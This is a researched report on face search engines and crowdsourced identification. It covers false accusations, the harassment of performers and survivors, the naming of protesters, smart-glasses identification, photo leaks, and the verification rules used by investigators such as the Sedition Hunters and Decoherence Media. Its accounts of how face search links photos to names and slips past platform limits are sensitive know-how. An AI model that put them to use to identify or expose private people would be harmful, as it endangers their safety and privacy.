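The best counts of how a false accusation spread come from the Boston Marathon bombing. Starbird and colleagues collected about 10.6 million tweets on the bombing and classified those that contained "Sunil" or "Tripathi". They found 22,819 tweets that spread the false accusation against Sunil Tripathi and 4,485 that corrected it, a ratio of about five to one.

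Other rumors were corrected less often. The ratio of false claims to corrections was about 18 to one for the rumor that US special forces or private security agents had carried out the attack, and 44 to one for a story about a girl killed while running the race. An earlier study of tweets after the 2010 earthquake in Chile had found roughly one correction for each false claim. That finding encouraged the hope that crowds correct themselves, but the Boston results suggest that they do so only partly.

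Between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., users linked Tripathi to the bombing in one to three tweets a minute, or about 1,000 at most, mostly as speculation. After the false claim that police had named him, the count rose more than a hundredfold, from 40 tweets in ten minutes to 4,690. The appearance of official confirmation spread the rumor far more widely than the resemblance had.

Corrections grew more slowly but eventually outnumbered the false tweets, around the time the FBI named the real suspects. The false claims then almost stopped within a few hours. Tripathi's family benefited from an unusually quick and conclusive identification of the real suspects. The crowd gets no such answer when the police never identify anyone or have no reason to look.

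Starbird and colleagues had incomplete data because Twitter supplied at most 50 tweets a second at busy times, the collection sometimes failed, and it covered only tweets with words such as "boston" or "bomb", so the real peak was probably higher. They also counted messages, not the people who saw or believed them.

In a separate study, Aditi Gupta and colleagues classified 29% of tweets about the bombing as rumors or fake content, 20% as accurate information, and the rest as opinions, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Wake of the Boston Marathon Bombing*. The nearly eight million tweets were too many to check by hand, so these percentages presumably come from a subset.

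Even a prompt denial may come after most of the sharing is over. Starbird and colleagues cite 2010 research which found that half of a tweet's retweets come within an hour and three-quarters within a day. Today's feeds may circulate posts for longer, but if these old figures are still roughly right, a correction that takes a day comes after about three-quarters of the reposts. On the day of the killing, Mallinson denied being the shooter, but he still tried to remove himself from social media, where he had been helping people with a rare form of arthritis.

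### What these cases can't show

In most of these cases, someone may have used a face search tool even though none was reported. A user who finds a match on PimEyes can post the two pictures with the words "I found him" and not mention the search. VICE found at least seven Twitter users who said they had used PimEyes to try to identify people at the Capitol, but others may have done so without saying so.

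The number of documented cases is therefore a poor guide to the true number. If reporters learn about the face search in only one of every 50 wrongful identifications where a crowd used one, a single documented case would suggest about 50 in total. If they always find out, there would be only one. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

Sometimes it is unclear even from close reporting what the tool contributed and what the user did. The Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes an online collage titled "Complete Exposure", with a woman's name, driver's license, home address and pictures from the classroom where she taught. It was unclear whether PimEyes had found all the photos, or even whether they all showed the same woman.

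Police errors are easier to trace than amateurs' errors because an arrest creates records, and a defense lawyer can ask how officers found the suspect. An amateur's search may leave no record outside the search company and the user's own account. The ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests that followed police use of face recognition, but the larger number of known police cases is poor evidence that police make more mistakes with these tools than amateurs do.

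Calculating an error rate requires counting both searches and mistakes. A company can count its searches, but it usually can't see whether a user closed the page, sent a tip to the police or posted a name. Joan Donovan, a researcher then at Harvard, told VICE that in crowdsourced hunts "the capacity for misidentification is really high". She may well be right, but a collection of failures can't show how high it is. VICE also describes a PimEyes search for a man who said he had been inside the Capitol, which led to a name that a local news outlet later confirmed.

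Reporters also look closely at famous crimes, especially when the accused has a strong alibi. They are much less likely to hear about someone whose date, landlord or neighbor believed a false match and never told that person why. A wrongful identification becomes visible only after somebody disproves it. Quintavalle had receipts and a lawyer, and Quinn had a university press office. Someone who was home alone during a crime that police never solve might remain accused, and anyone collecting cases later could count the identification as correct.

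In a better study, researchers would collect accusations as people post them, before anyone knows which are right. They would ask the posters how they found each name, then follow each case until independent evidence settled it. Some posters would lie or refuse to answer, and some cases would never be settled. But the researchers could at least compare error rates for names found through face search and names found in other ways.

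## Who is exposed when the match is correct?

More accurate software reduces wrongful identifications, but it also correctly identifies more people. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, 300 of the people searched for are in the index. If the software's chance of finding each of them rises from 90% to 99.5%, users identify nearly 300 people instead of 270. Some of those additional people may have good reasons not to want a stranger to find them.

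A correct match usually leads to pages that were already public, and the harm comes from connecting them. A person may use one name with family and another with an audience, or have a past that no longer appears when people look them up. Keeping these things separate used to work fairly well because hardly anyone could search for a face.

### Intimate images: Cher Scarlett

Cher Scarlett, a software engineer known for organizing workers at Apple, tried PimEyes in February 2022 after a CNN reporter sent her an article about it. Metz's *She thought a dark moment in her past was forgotten* reports that Scarlett first uploaded pictures of her mother and teenage daughter to see whether the software would mistake them for her. It didn't, so she tried her own face. The results included recent portraits, false matches with Britney Spears, and explicit images from 2005. She was 19 at the time and,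 she said, had been coerced into humiliating and sometimes violent sexual acts on camera. At first she thought somebody had pasted her face onto another body.

Scarlett had taken a new surname in 2018. A new name can keep a person's past out of an ordinary web search, but not out of a face search.

She then spent months trying to get the images out of the results. She paid about $80 a month for a plan that let her hide results, then about $300 for one with a deeper search, which found additional explicit pictures. With other people's help, she sent copyright requests to websites, but they ignored them, and she didn't own the copyright. In mid-March she used PimEyes' free opt-out, which required a photo of her face and an identity document. PimEyes approved the request on April 5, three days after she published an essay about the experience, and told her it had removed the results containing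 her face.

On May 19, Metz searched for Scarlett with her permission. A recent portrait produced 73 results, but PimEyes displayed only two, neither explicit. A photo from 2005 produced numerous explicit images. The New York Times ran its own search about a month after the approval and got more than 100 results, again including the explicit images.

PimEyes' owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, told the newspaper that an opt-out hides existing photos that are very similar to the submitted one, but doesn't block searches for the face. Pictures from another year or angle can therefore stay in the results, and PimEyes keeps adding new ones. This doesn't fully explain what Metz found. Scarlett said the 2005 photo was the one she had submitted for the opt-out, and some of the explicit images seemed to date from the same period, so they should have been among the easiest for the opt-out to catch.

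Gobronidze also argued that the real problem is the photos and the people who uploaded them. He has a point, since the originals would remain online if PimEyes closed, and Scarlett learned about them only because of the search. But PimEyes lets anyone with a picture of her and $30 look for the images, whereas a stranger would previously have had to come across them and recognize her. Scarlett told The New York Times that she was glad to have found them first and felt lucky that she had. PimEyes refunded the $299.99 plan.

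Other users search for such images on purpose. One man told The New York Times that he used PimEyes to learn the real names of actresses in pornographic films and to look for explicit photos of his Facebook friends. He could also mistake someone else in an explicit photo for a friend. When the newspaper searched for its own female journalists, the false matches often came from pornography sites.

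### Adult performers: the FindFace campaign

The first large campaign of this kind that journalists documented followed an art project meant to show how invasive the app FindFace was. In early April 2016, the artist Egor Tsvetkov photographed strangers on the St. Petersburg subway and used FindFace to match them to their pages on VKontakte, the Russian social network. Three days after the press covered his project, users of the forum Dvach began using the app to find the pages of women who appeared in pornography or on a site that advertised prostitution, according to Global Voices' *Facial Recognition Service Becomes a Weapon Against Russian Porn Actresses* (2016).

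The Dvach users messaged the women's families and friends about the women's work. They also saved copies of the women's VKontakte pages, so a woman couldn't remove the information by deleting her account or changing its privacy settings. They said they were morally outraged, but they also complained that women like these ignored men like them.

After a complaint from an anti-sexist community, VKontakte quickly banned the group where the harassers organized, but relatives had already read some of the messages. FindFace's founder, Maxim Perlin, said he had no way to prevent such harassment but would help find the people responsible.

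Dvach users did the same in 2019 with a newer service, FindClone. AlgorithmWatch found that they discussed contacting the women's relatives and their children's school friends. That December, a member of an online forum for escorts warned other members that clients could now find their personal profiles from a single screenshot.

Harassers can do this without face search. In 2020, Dvach users exposed the actresses in another pornographic film, and AlgorithmWatch saw no sign that they had used face recognition. A Russian feminist who received death threats for defending those women argued that anyone determined to hurt them could have done so ten years earlier. She is right about determined people, but the tools matter more for everyone else, because they cut a long search for one woman to a few seconds, and anyone can repeat it for the next. In 2019 a Chinese programmer claimed to have identified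 100,000 women on adult websites so that men could check whether their girlfriends were among them. The number is only his claim, but nobody would attempt such a list by hand. According to POGO, he reportedly shut the project down after a public outcry.

### People in a research dataset

Researchers have shown that removing names from a collection of photos doesn't make the people in it anonymous. ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million pictures from the web, sorted by what they show, and engineers have used it for years to train and test image recognition software. It includes many people who never agreed to be in it. Some categories, such as "bikini", contain photos of women on beaches taken without their knowledge.

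Prabhu and Birhane (2020) report in *Large Datasets* that they could "easily map" people in these pictures to real identities using reverse image search. Most were women, and they included teachers, medical workers and professors. The researchers alerted the dataset's curators but published no names, numbers or image locations because they feared that details would draw attention to the victims.

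Without numbers, nobody can tell whether they identified most of the people they tried to identify or only a few. It is also unclear how often they needed to compare faces, since finding the same picture with a caption naming the person would have been enough. Face search extends the risk to people whose original page has disappeared or never named them, as long as another photo of them is online.

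### Survivors in the Epstein files

On January 30, 2026, the US Justice Department released its largest set of files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who sexually abused girls and young women. The law that ordered the release also protected the victims' identities, but the department's redactions failed in many places. Associated Press reporters found police reports that named victims who had never come forward, according to Newsday (2026). In one set of more than 100 photos of a young woman, the department had blacked out nearly every image but left her whole face visible in the last.

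Six months later, DW's *Epstein files* (2026) still found dozens of files with names, faces, email addresses or other details that could identify survivors, witnesses and informants. In one transcript, a survivor's name was hidden until the final page, where a lawyer thanked her by name. Survivors have since described harassment, humiliation and physical threats.

The failed redactions caused this exposure. Neither news report mentions face search, which nobody needs to identify a survivor whose name is printed in a document.

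Face search could add to the harm where a file shows a face but no name. A user could search for the face and find the woman's current workplace or family photos, so one unredacted image might undo the redactions in many others. In principle, if a face search engine had indexed a picture from the files, someone who looked up a survivor for an unrelated reason, such as a date or a job application, could also learn about the abuse.

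Taking a file down later only partly protects the people in it. DW found that more than 500,000 files had disappeared from the department's website between the first days of the release and mid-February, but it could make the comparison only because a data preservation project had kept copies. Other people may have copies too, and they can still run any face in them through a search tool.

### Children and people in hiding

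There is less evidence about children. AlgorithmWatch reported that when Dvach users offered their spare FindClone searches to others, some people responded with photos of teenagers. One photo showed a teenager with a rainbow backpack giving an interview at a demonstration. It is unclear whether anyone found the teenager or what happened afterwards.

PimEyes has held children's photos. When Scarlett uploaded pictures of her daughter in 2022, it returned photos of other children. The following year, Gobronidze told NPR that the company had intercepted only a few hundred cases of misuse, such as stalking or searching for children (Allyn, 2023, *'Too dangerous'*). But that number includes only the misuse PimEyes noticed, and a stalker who uploads one ordinary portrait looks like any other customer.

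Children depend on others to keep their pictures private. A parent, school or sports club may have posted the photo that makes a match possible, and the page it appears on may show who the child is and where they spend their afternoons.

People who have fled a violent partner also have a lot to lose from a correct match, because the partner already has plenty of photos to search with. 404 Media's *Viral ‘Cheater Buster’ Sites Use Facial Recognition* reports on websites that find a person's Tinder profile from a photo of their face and show their approximate location at different times. Tinder itself doesn't let users look up a particular person. The sites are aimed mostly at people who suspect their partner of cheating, but 404 Media's tests confirmed that they work for anyone who uploads a picture.

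PimEyes sells alerts when a new photo of a face appears online. US senator Blackburn (2025) warned in a letter that such an alert could reach a stalker or trafficker. Both scenarios are possible harms, not documented attacks.

The documented cases come from Moscow, where police search street-camera footage with the algorithm behind FindFace. A lawyer and the head of a women's shelter told AlgorithmWatch that police had used the cameras to find women who had escaped to the capital from abusive husbands. The husband only had to report his wife missing. Police detained one woman after a camera filmed her on the subway. These cases are little evidence of how often abusers use public face search engines, but they show that a correct match can put someone in danger.

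### Naming strangers for entertainment

In 2023, a TikTok account with about 90,000 followers used face search to name strangers who had done nothing wrong. It picked people from other viral videos or from suggestions in the comments, then revealed their full names, social media profiles and sometimes their employers. 404 Media's *The End of Privacy is a Taylor Swift Fan TikTok Account* reports that millions of people liked the videos. One person the account named said they "felt a bit violated really". A video that named a cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert was still up when Allyn reported on the trend that October.

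TikTok told 404 Media that the account broke no rules because it seemed to use only public information. But the account also connected that information. The video was public, and the cameraman's name may well have been too, yet viewers couldn't link them until somebody searched for his face. The account's owner apparently chose to delete its dozens of videos the week after 404 Media's first article.

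Crowds often identify strangers without any special software. *TikTok, Do Your Thing* (Gilbert, Wei and Kotut, 2025) examined 60 videos in which users asked for help finding an attractive stranger they had seen in public. In 40 of the videos, the stranger seemed unaware of the camera. The researchers judged that 19 of the 60 people were successfully identified. The comments gave a social media account for 13 of them and a full name for seven.

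Some of those 19 may be mistakes. The researchers counted a stranger as found if someone who resembled them came forward, or if several commenters gave the same name or account. The false accusation after the Boston Marathon bombing also came from many people repeating one name. The videos also aren't a random sample, so the study can't be used to estimate how often such requests succeed.

Of 1,901 top comments, 883 supported the search and 310 disapproved. Many of the critics just told the person filming to go and talk to the stranger, and only one comment used the word "privacy". Viewers who enjoy a romantic search may not consider that the stranger might already have a partner or a stalker, or might not want attention.

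### Masked protesters

In January 2025, a video from a rally against Israel in New York showed a woman with only her eyes visible between a mask and a headscarf. Within days, photos of her whole face were circulating online with her name and employer. A small company, Stellar Technologies, said its tool NesherAI had identified her, according to ABC News' *Private groups work to identify, report student protesters for possible deportation*. Pro-Israel groups claimed her employer soon fired her. The employer confirmed only that she had not worked there since early that year, and on her lawyer's advice, the woman declined to comment.

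The match was probably right, though nobody has published an independent check. The software has little to work with when only the eyes are visible, as the tests on masked senators showed, so the choice of index may have mattered a great deal. Eliyahu Hawila, who built NesherAI, told a reporter that he had just added thousands of photos from social media. If they came mostly from activists' accounts, the right person was more likely to be in the index, and there were far fewer strangers to confuse her with than in a search of the whole web. An opponent with a short list of likely people can get useful results even from a poor image.

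During the same demonstration for the reporter, the tool matched another masked protester to publicity photos of a New York artist. Hawila said he would report her to the police for assault. ABC News doesn't say that anyone confirmed the match first.

Hawila also passed protesters' names to groups that wanted them fired, disciplined or deported. One of these groups, the right-wing Jewish group Betar, said it had sent the US government a list of foreign students and academics, and that NesherAI had identified some of them. The Intercept (2026) reports that Betar members made a show of filming people's faces at a New York vigil for a six-year-old girl killed in Gaza, and said they would use face recognition to give names to the Department of Homeland Security.

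At first it was unclear whether officials used such lists, and the department said it was not "working with" Betar. A Homeland Security official later testified that the government had targeted protesters using lists from Betar and another group, Canary Mission, according to Newsday. But the testimony doesn't show that a face match led to any particular arrest. Mahmoud Khalil, the best-known student the government detained, had helped lead the protests at Columbia University and given interviews, so his opponents could have learned his name without face search software.

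The threat affected people who were never matched to anything. One Columbia student from South Asia shut down her social media accounts and canceled a trip to see her husband in Canada. At two other universities, some international students asked protest groups to take their names off membership lists.

Activists and their opponents can both use these tools, as they did in Moscow in 2019. After activists published the names of police officers who had beaten demonstrators, several officers complained of threats. A few days later, a website appeared that claimed to identify the demonstrators, with links to their VKontakte pages. According to a political scientist whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed, police then began to cover their faces and to use face recognition to find protesters at home a few hours after an event. The protesters ended up worse off because the officers could hide their faces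 behind helmets and had the state's cameras.

### From uploaded photos to smart glasses

In every case so far, somebody had a picture before deciding to search for it. Smart glasses with a camera can remove most of the delay between the picture and the search. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated a system that could name strangers as they walked past. Gilbert and colleagues cite it as a recent example of identification in public.

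The students' system, I-XRAY, combined existing products. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses only supplied the video. PimEyes searched for the faces, and a language model read the linked pages to work out a likely name. The system then looked for personal details in commercial databases and sent them to a phone. The students said they wanted to warn people, and they did not release their code.

A face search user has to open the links and piece together a name, which had given people some protection. The demonstration automated that step and identified people standing nearby. Someone who finds an old photo online may not know where its subject is today, but someone wearing the glasses can see the person they have identified and follow them.

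As of September 2026, face recognition for Meta's glasses seemed nearly ready but not switched on. Meta could presumably turn on the dormant code mentioned earlier with a software update. The danger would depend mainly on which faces the glasses can search. Glasses that recognize only the wearer's saved contacts would help someone who forgets names, or a blind person who wants to know which friend has entered the room. Glasses that search the web could identify almost anyone with a public photo.

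People can also identify strangers with just a phone, though more slowly. The Cook County State's Attorney's *Data Privacy Alert* (September 2024) warned that a PimEyes user could photograph someone in a Chicago courthouse and find their identity and online presence. Witnesses, jurors and victims often have no choice about being there.

### The photos that users upload

A search that finds nothing can also expose people, because the service may keep the photo used to search. For example, the people-finder site ClarityCheck left more than 9 million image files open to anyone with the right web address, in a leak that became public in August 2026. The security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found the address in the site's public code. The files took up about 450 gigabytes, and many were in folders named "faces" and "profiles", according to The Next Web's *A “private and secure” face-search tool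 left 9 million photos exposed*. They showed adults, teenagers and children.

9to5Mac notes that the leaked files included cropped and resized copies, so the leak didn't expose 9 million different people. Arntz reports that ClarityCheck says it doesn't use facial recognition, so it may not strictly be a face search engine. That makes little difference to the people pictured, since the site still invites users to "identify anyone in a photo", and many of them had probably never heard of it.

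The dates on some files suggested that ClarityCheck had kept them beyond its stated limit of 14 days. Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026) reports that a second flaw exposed people's email addresses and phone numbers. The Next Web adds that physical addresses could appear too. Reporters found no direct link between those details and the photos.

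ClarityCheck objected to the words "publicly exposed" because search engines didn't list the web address. But the files had no password, and the company restricted access only after WIRED contacted it in July, although Fowler had alerted it earlier. Fowler found no sign that anyone had misused the images, but without access logs he couldn't tell whether anyone had downloaded them.

Businesses that have nothing to do with face search leak photos too. vpnMentor's *Nearly 500k UK Health Club Chain Members' Images Exposed* (2024) describes another open database that Fowler found, with 474,651 images from the British gym chain Total Fitness, including profile pictures of members and their children. Anyone who copied one of those pictures could have run it through a face search tool, even if the file gave no name.

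## What have careful volunteer investigators achieved, and by what rules?

Volunteers have helped the FBI identify hundreds of people who took part in the attack on the US Capitol. A small newsroom has named more than 300 people in photos from the Epstein files, spending a few hundred dollars plus its own time. In both projects, face recognition supplied leads and people did most of the work. Both also adopted rules against naming certain people in public, though the Capitol volunteers did so only after some of them had named the wrong people.

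### The Sedition Hunters

The Sedition Hunters, volunteers who examined footage of the January 6, 2021 riot, had an unusual amount of evidence because many rioters had filmed themselves. Much of their work didn't involve face recognition. Michigan Public's *The FBI Keeps Using Clues From Volunteer Sleuths* describes a stay-at-home mother who listed details such as a pink hat in a spreadsheet so that others could find the same person from another angle. A Danish volunteer, Tommy Carstensen, used background music to work out when people had filmed their videos. A smaller group, the Deep State Dogs, followed the hand of a man who had used a Taser on a police officer frame by frame to identify him. When they found a clear view of his face, they sent a compilation to the FBI.

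*Sedition Hunters* (Venkatagiri, Mohanty and colleagues, 2021) also describes face search tools that the volunteers built themselves. The indexes held faces from footage of the riot, so uploading a rioter's face returned more pictures from that day rather than a name. This was useful because a man who was masked in one video might have shown his face in another. A false match could still lead volunteers to blame one rioter for what another did, but not to accuse someone who had stayed at home. The developer of one tool kept it from linking faces to names for fear of misidentifications.

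To find a suspect's name, the volunteers combined the best pictures of that person into a poster captioned "Do you know" and asked people to share it. This method relies on people who know the suspect rather than strangers comparing photos.

By August 2021, prosecutors had filed more than 575 federal complaints, at least 13 of which mentioned the Sedition Hunters by name. Others cited individual volunteers' accounts or unnamed tipsters. One arrest warrant used the volunteers' nickname for the suspect 13 times. A judge postponed another rioter's sentencing after the volunteers found video that appeared to show him assaulting an officer, which prosecutors had not charged him with. Yousef reports in *Amateur sleuths help to identify hundreds of suspected Jan. 6 rioters* that a year after the riot, the FBI was still following up on hundreds of names the volunteers had supplied.

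Nobody has published how many of the names were wrong. President Trump pardoned nearly all of the defendants in January 2025, so courts will never test some of the identifications. In one known mistake, users took the retired Chicago firefighter for the man in the "CFD" hat. Venkatagiri and colleagues describe a related error, in which AI enhancement added what looked like tape to a photo of a suspect's hat and people concluded that he had covered the logo.

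After several misidentifications, prominent accounts began telling people to send names to the FBI instead of posting them. Many posters included this instruction in the image.

In *Sedition Hunters*, a second Virginia Tech study, Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) tried to measure what the community talked about. They collected 321,662 English-language tweets that 65,282 users posted with the group's hashtag over a year. About 92% were retweets. Software sorted the rest into 119 topics, the largest of which consisted of requests to share pictures of suspects and contact the FBI. Almost half of the tweets fit no topic, so the topics give only a partial picture of the discussion.

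Yu and colleagues also report growing concern for privacy, based on the posts asking people not to use real names. They did not count these posts month by month, so the earlier study's finding that the instructions followed a run of mistakes is better evidence of a change. Neither study measured accuracy, and both relied heavily on public tweets, although volunteers were supposed to send names privately.

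### The Epstein Photo Network

Decoherence Media, a nonprofit investigative outlet, published the Epstein Photo Network in May 2026, a website that shows who appears with whom in the photos that the US government released. *Data journalists start news site to track extremist movements* (Tani, 2025) describes the outlet's two founders as veteran data journalists, and one of them, Tristan Lee, used to work at Bellingcat. Their project therefore shows what experienced people can do with tools that any amateur can buy.

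The title of Lee's (2026) announcement, *We identified more than 400 people in photos from the Epstein files*, gives a higher number than its text, which says the outlet identified "more than 300" people and manually verified each one. According to the subtitle, nobody had previously reported on 170 of the people.

Lee used Amazon's Rekognition to compare faces in the files with reference photos of known people, from sources such as news articles. Lee set the threshold at 99% and also looked for supporting evidence in emails and social media posts. Making relatively few comparisons greatly reduced the risk of false matches. If the photos contained 30,000 faces and Lee compared each with reference photos of 400 people, that would make 12 million comparisons, under 1% of the number in a single PimEyes search in 2022. These would produce about 24 false matches at the rate the ACLU found with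 Rekognition's looser 80% threshold, but probably none if the software did as well as in Amazon's own test at 99%.

Lee told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that there were "a few" false matches. Party snapshots, with their odd angles and bad lighting, may be harder to match than the photos Amazon used. Lee flagged the less certain matches and checked them by eye. The settings missed many more genuine matches than they produced false ones. Lee preferred this because leaving someone unnamed does much less harm than giving them the wrong name.

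Lee had hoped to avoid looking through all 25,000 images but had to, because the software would detect a person's face in one photo and miss it in another taken seconds later, when the person had turned away. The project took about two months, and Lee's own time was by far the largest resource it used. Amazon charged around $200, PimEyes $30 a month, and FaceCheck.ID $50 for credits.

The outlet also had to decide whom to leave out. If there was any sign that Epstein had abused a woman, such as court documents or testimony, Lee removed her from the site and deleted every picture of her from its storage. The files also showed many young women, often connected with modeling, who had no other clear link to Epstein, and Lee didn't try to identify them. That choice can protect victims who have never told anyone and so wouldn't be on a list of known victims. Lee did name three women who had made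 credible claims of abuse, because they had also played key roles in Epstein's operation, for example as recruiters. Another editor could reasonably have left them out.

Lee found PimEyes more reliable than FaceCheck.ID. When PimEyes returned a result, there was a good chance it was the right person. FaceCheck.ID gave many more false matches but seemed to cover more of Instagram and Facebook. This is one user's experience, and the way Lee worked may have exaggerated the difference. Lee usually tried FaceCheck.ID only when PimEyes hadn't helped, so it got the harder faces, including more people who were in neither index. Many of Epstein's acquaintances were also prominent people with plenty of photos online, which makes any match more likely to be right.

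Decoherence Media's *Epstein Network* doesn't establish what anyone did, and it states on its home page that inclusion does not imply knowledge of Epstein's crimes or participation in them. But its diagram connects any two people with a line if they appear together in even one image, and someone who sees only a screenshot of the diagram won't see the disclaimer.

### Letting visitors upload a face

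Visitors to the Epstein Photo Network choose from names that its makers have checked, while visitors to epstein-data.com can upload any face and judge the results themselves. *Reverse Image Search for the Epstein Files*, by the site's maker, rhowardstone, describes an index of 29,128 faces and a slider that sets the minimum similarity score. If the visitor sets a threshold that allows one false match per million comparisons, about one search in 34 would return a stranger. If the visitor lowers the threshold so that it allows one false match per 1,000 comparisons, each search would return about 29 strangers.

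Such a tool has legitimate uses. People often pass off AI-generated or unrelated pictures as photos "from the Epstein files", and a search can show whether anything similar is in the release. But a visitor can also upload a picture of a colleague or ex-partner, and even a weak match then links that person to a notorious sex offender.

EpsteinWiki, whose *Face Files* uses the same face recognition service, calls the matches "best guesses, not identifications" and leaves survivors out. It also asks visitors not to upload photos of private people or children. These precautions are sensible, but the last one depends entirely on visitors complying, and someone suspicious of a neighbor is the person most likely to ignore it.

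The people who run these archives have worked together to protect survivors. On May 14, 2026, Rye Howard-Stone, who built the upload tool, alerted another archive, Epstein Exposed, to a file with unredacted nude photos of a young survivor. Epstein Exposed's *We Took Down 1,793 Documents Today* (2026) reports that over the next three days the archive combined several researchers' lists of harmful files into one list of 1,074. The researchers included Lee and Carstensen, the Dane who had worked on the Capitol footage and now runs his own Epstein archive (Craig, 2026, *Why data sleuths are archiving the Jeffrey Epstein files*). A further check found 719 entries that led to the same files under other reference numbers and would otherwise have stayed online. Howard-Stone had also used image search to look for pictures similar to those already blocked, and found 12 more.

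The archive Epstein Exposed removed the reference numbers from its "withheld" pages so that nobody could use them to find copies elsewhere. It later planned to publish a list of all blocked files for other archives to use, but anyone who had kept the original release could use that list to find the most harmful files. Sharing the list privately among archives would be slower but safer.

### Bellingcat, and a fugitive in Berlin

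Professional investigators have used face search for several years. *Facial Recognition Made Easy*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, credits it with helping Bellingcat identify separatists linked to the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. The guide also describes how fact-checkers at the Belgian magazine Knack investigated a photo that US and UK media said showed a retired Russian general recalled to fight in Ukraine. PimEyes found no match for the man but found matches for two other people in the picture, which gave the fact-checkers a starting point. Further research showed that he was a former border guard.

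Bellingcat's best-known face search was for Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing militant group that carried out bombings and assassinations in West Germany. She had been in hiding for about 30 years. In 2023 the makers of a German podcast asked the Bellingcat journalist Michael Colborne to search for her using old wanted photos. Using PimEyes, he found recent pictures of a woman at a capoeira club in Berlin in about half an hour. The podcast team could not confirm that the woman was Klette.

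Police arrested Klette in Berlin in February 2024. They said a tip from the public the previous November had led them to her, so the search that found her photos apparently didn't cause the arrest. The search was still impressive, given how old the wanted photos were. The case also shows the value of waiting to name someone, because if the woman in the pictures hadn't been Klette, naming her would have accused an innocent capoeira student of terrorism.

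### What each rule prevents

The most formal rules are in the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2020. It sets standards for collecting online evidence that courts and human rights inquiries can use. GIJN's guide is shorter and written for reporters, and the volunteers' own rules are shorter still, often short enough to fit on a poster.

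All of them require some form of independent corroboration, which guards against look-alikes. In the earlier example, 1,000 searches returned 270 right people and 1,000 strangers. Suppose an investigator checks something unrelated to the face, such as travel or work records, and that 90% of the right people pass but only 1% of the strangers do. That leaves 243 right people and 10 strangers, so 96% of the remaining names are right. A second face search isn't independent corroboration, because it only measures the resemblance again.

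The Berkeley Protocol also tells investigators to consider several explanations without favoring one. This rule would have been useful in Los Angeles, where people disagreed about what the man in the photo was doing.

A second reviewer can catch mistakes that the first has stopped noticing. If two untrained people each accept 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones, and both have to agree, they keep about 44 of the 1,000 strangers and 121 of the 270 right people. This raises the share of right people among those kept from 46% with one reviewer to 73%, but discards more than half of the true matches. The real improvement will be smaller because the two people's errors are correlated. GIJN tells reporters to discuss any use of face recognition with an editor, but most amateurs don't have one and would have to ask someone else who is willing to tell them no.

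Keeping a record of the evidence protects against faulty memory and web pages that disappear. The Berkeley Protocol calls for saving the page, its address, the time of collection and a hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. Lee sometimes had to reconstruct a chain of evidence days later, and regretted not documenting the work more carefully from the start. Without a record, a reviewer can't tell whether a name came from a caption, a similarity score or somebody's guess.

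When volunteers send names privately, a wrong match reaches someone who can check it before it reaches a crowd. It can still do harm, since police can arrest the wrong person too. Volunteers also disagree about who should receive a name. One member of a group investigating the Oath Keepers, a far-right militia, told Yousef that she opposed mass incarceration, so her group sends its findings to journalists. The Deep State Dogs sent the FBI the name of a woman who had directed rioters through a bullhorn, and the group also worked with a reporter for The New Yorker. The woman acknowledged to the magazine that she had been involved, which confirmed the match much better than further comparison of her face could have.

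Private tips and checks still let some errors through, so people need a way to get them corrected. Epstein Exposed promises to process survivors' removal requests within 24 hours and doesn't ask for documents as proof. It also logs who flagged each file and why, so it can review disputed decisions. On social media, people often have nobody to ask for a correction. Months after the retired firefighter cleared his name, Venkatagiri and colleagues still found tweets accusing him, including one from an account with more than 26,000 followers.

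### Why a crowd doesn't keep to them

The Sedition Hunters had no formal leader, but some of their accounts had a wide reach. In Yu and colleagues' data, 30,429 of the 63,859 accounts in the retweet network (48%) had retweeted the main Sedition Hunters account at least once, while that account never retweeted anyone. The people who ran it put "don't post names" on their posters, which reached about half of the network directly, and everyone who shared a poster also shared the rule.

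The rule was also fairly easy to follow. Volunteers could coordinate by using a nickname for a suspect, and they could send the real name to the FBI. They could later see their work cited in court papers, so someone who mainly wanted recognition could get it without naming anybody in public. A publisher like Decoherence Media has other reasons to be careful, since its founders work under their own names and a false accusation could damage their reputations or lead to a lawsuit.

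Mistakes seem to have taught the volunteers caution as well. The member of the Oath Keepers group said the early errors had made them "professionalize a little bit more". She had also learned what exposure feels like when people published pictures of where she lived. But groups that made mistakes and gave up aren't around to be interviewed, so it is hard to know how often volunteers learn from their mistakes.

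Even the Sedition Hunters could only ask people to follow their rules. Yu and colleagues found no way to monitor posts or stop people from naming suspects, and warned that terrible mistakes could easily happen again. They also pointed out that a community built around a few accounts is vulnerable to disinformation, because a falsehood from one of those accounts would spread as quickly as a good rule.

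In a crowd with no such center, a rule against naming people fails if one person breaks it. Suppose each person who sees a candidate's name has a 99.9% chance of keeping it private. The chance that nobody posts it is 99% in a group of ten, 37% among 1,000 people, and close to zero among 10,000. The person who posts it is also likely to be one of the most certain, who may not be the best informed. Small groups can keep a name private while they check it, but a popular thread can't, even if almost everyone in it is careful.

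The Epstein files attracted crowds of this kind as well as careful archivists. The University of Wollongong's *Epstein files reveal the power*, a commentary by a researcher in cybersecurity and psychology, reports that online mobs and some politicians falsely accused ordinary people whose pictures appeared in old FBI photo lineups. The people who posted the pictures assumed that anyone shown in the files was an accomplice, but most faces in a lineup are normally fillers, not suspects.

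## Do the limits set by the tools themselves work?

PimEyes forbids most of what amateur investigators do with it, but it has no reliable way to stop them. Its limits depend on users telling the truth or on software detecting unusual behavior, but an amateur may need only one ordinary-looking search. Outside tests have found gaps in its block on children's faces, its opt-out and its block on Illinois.

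### "Self-search only"

"Any search pertaining to other individuals is strictly prohibited" under PimEyes' terms, as Blackburn quoted them in September 2025. Users agree to the terms by ticking a few boxes. In 2021 the company acknowledged in CNN's *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool* that people were breaking this rule to look for Capitol rioters. It said such searches were unavoidable because it couldn't verify who was searching for a face.

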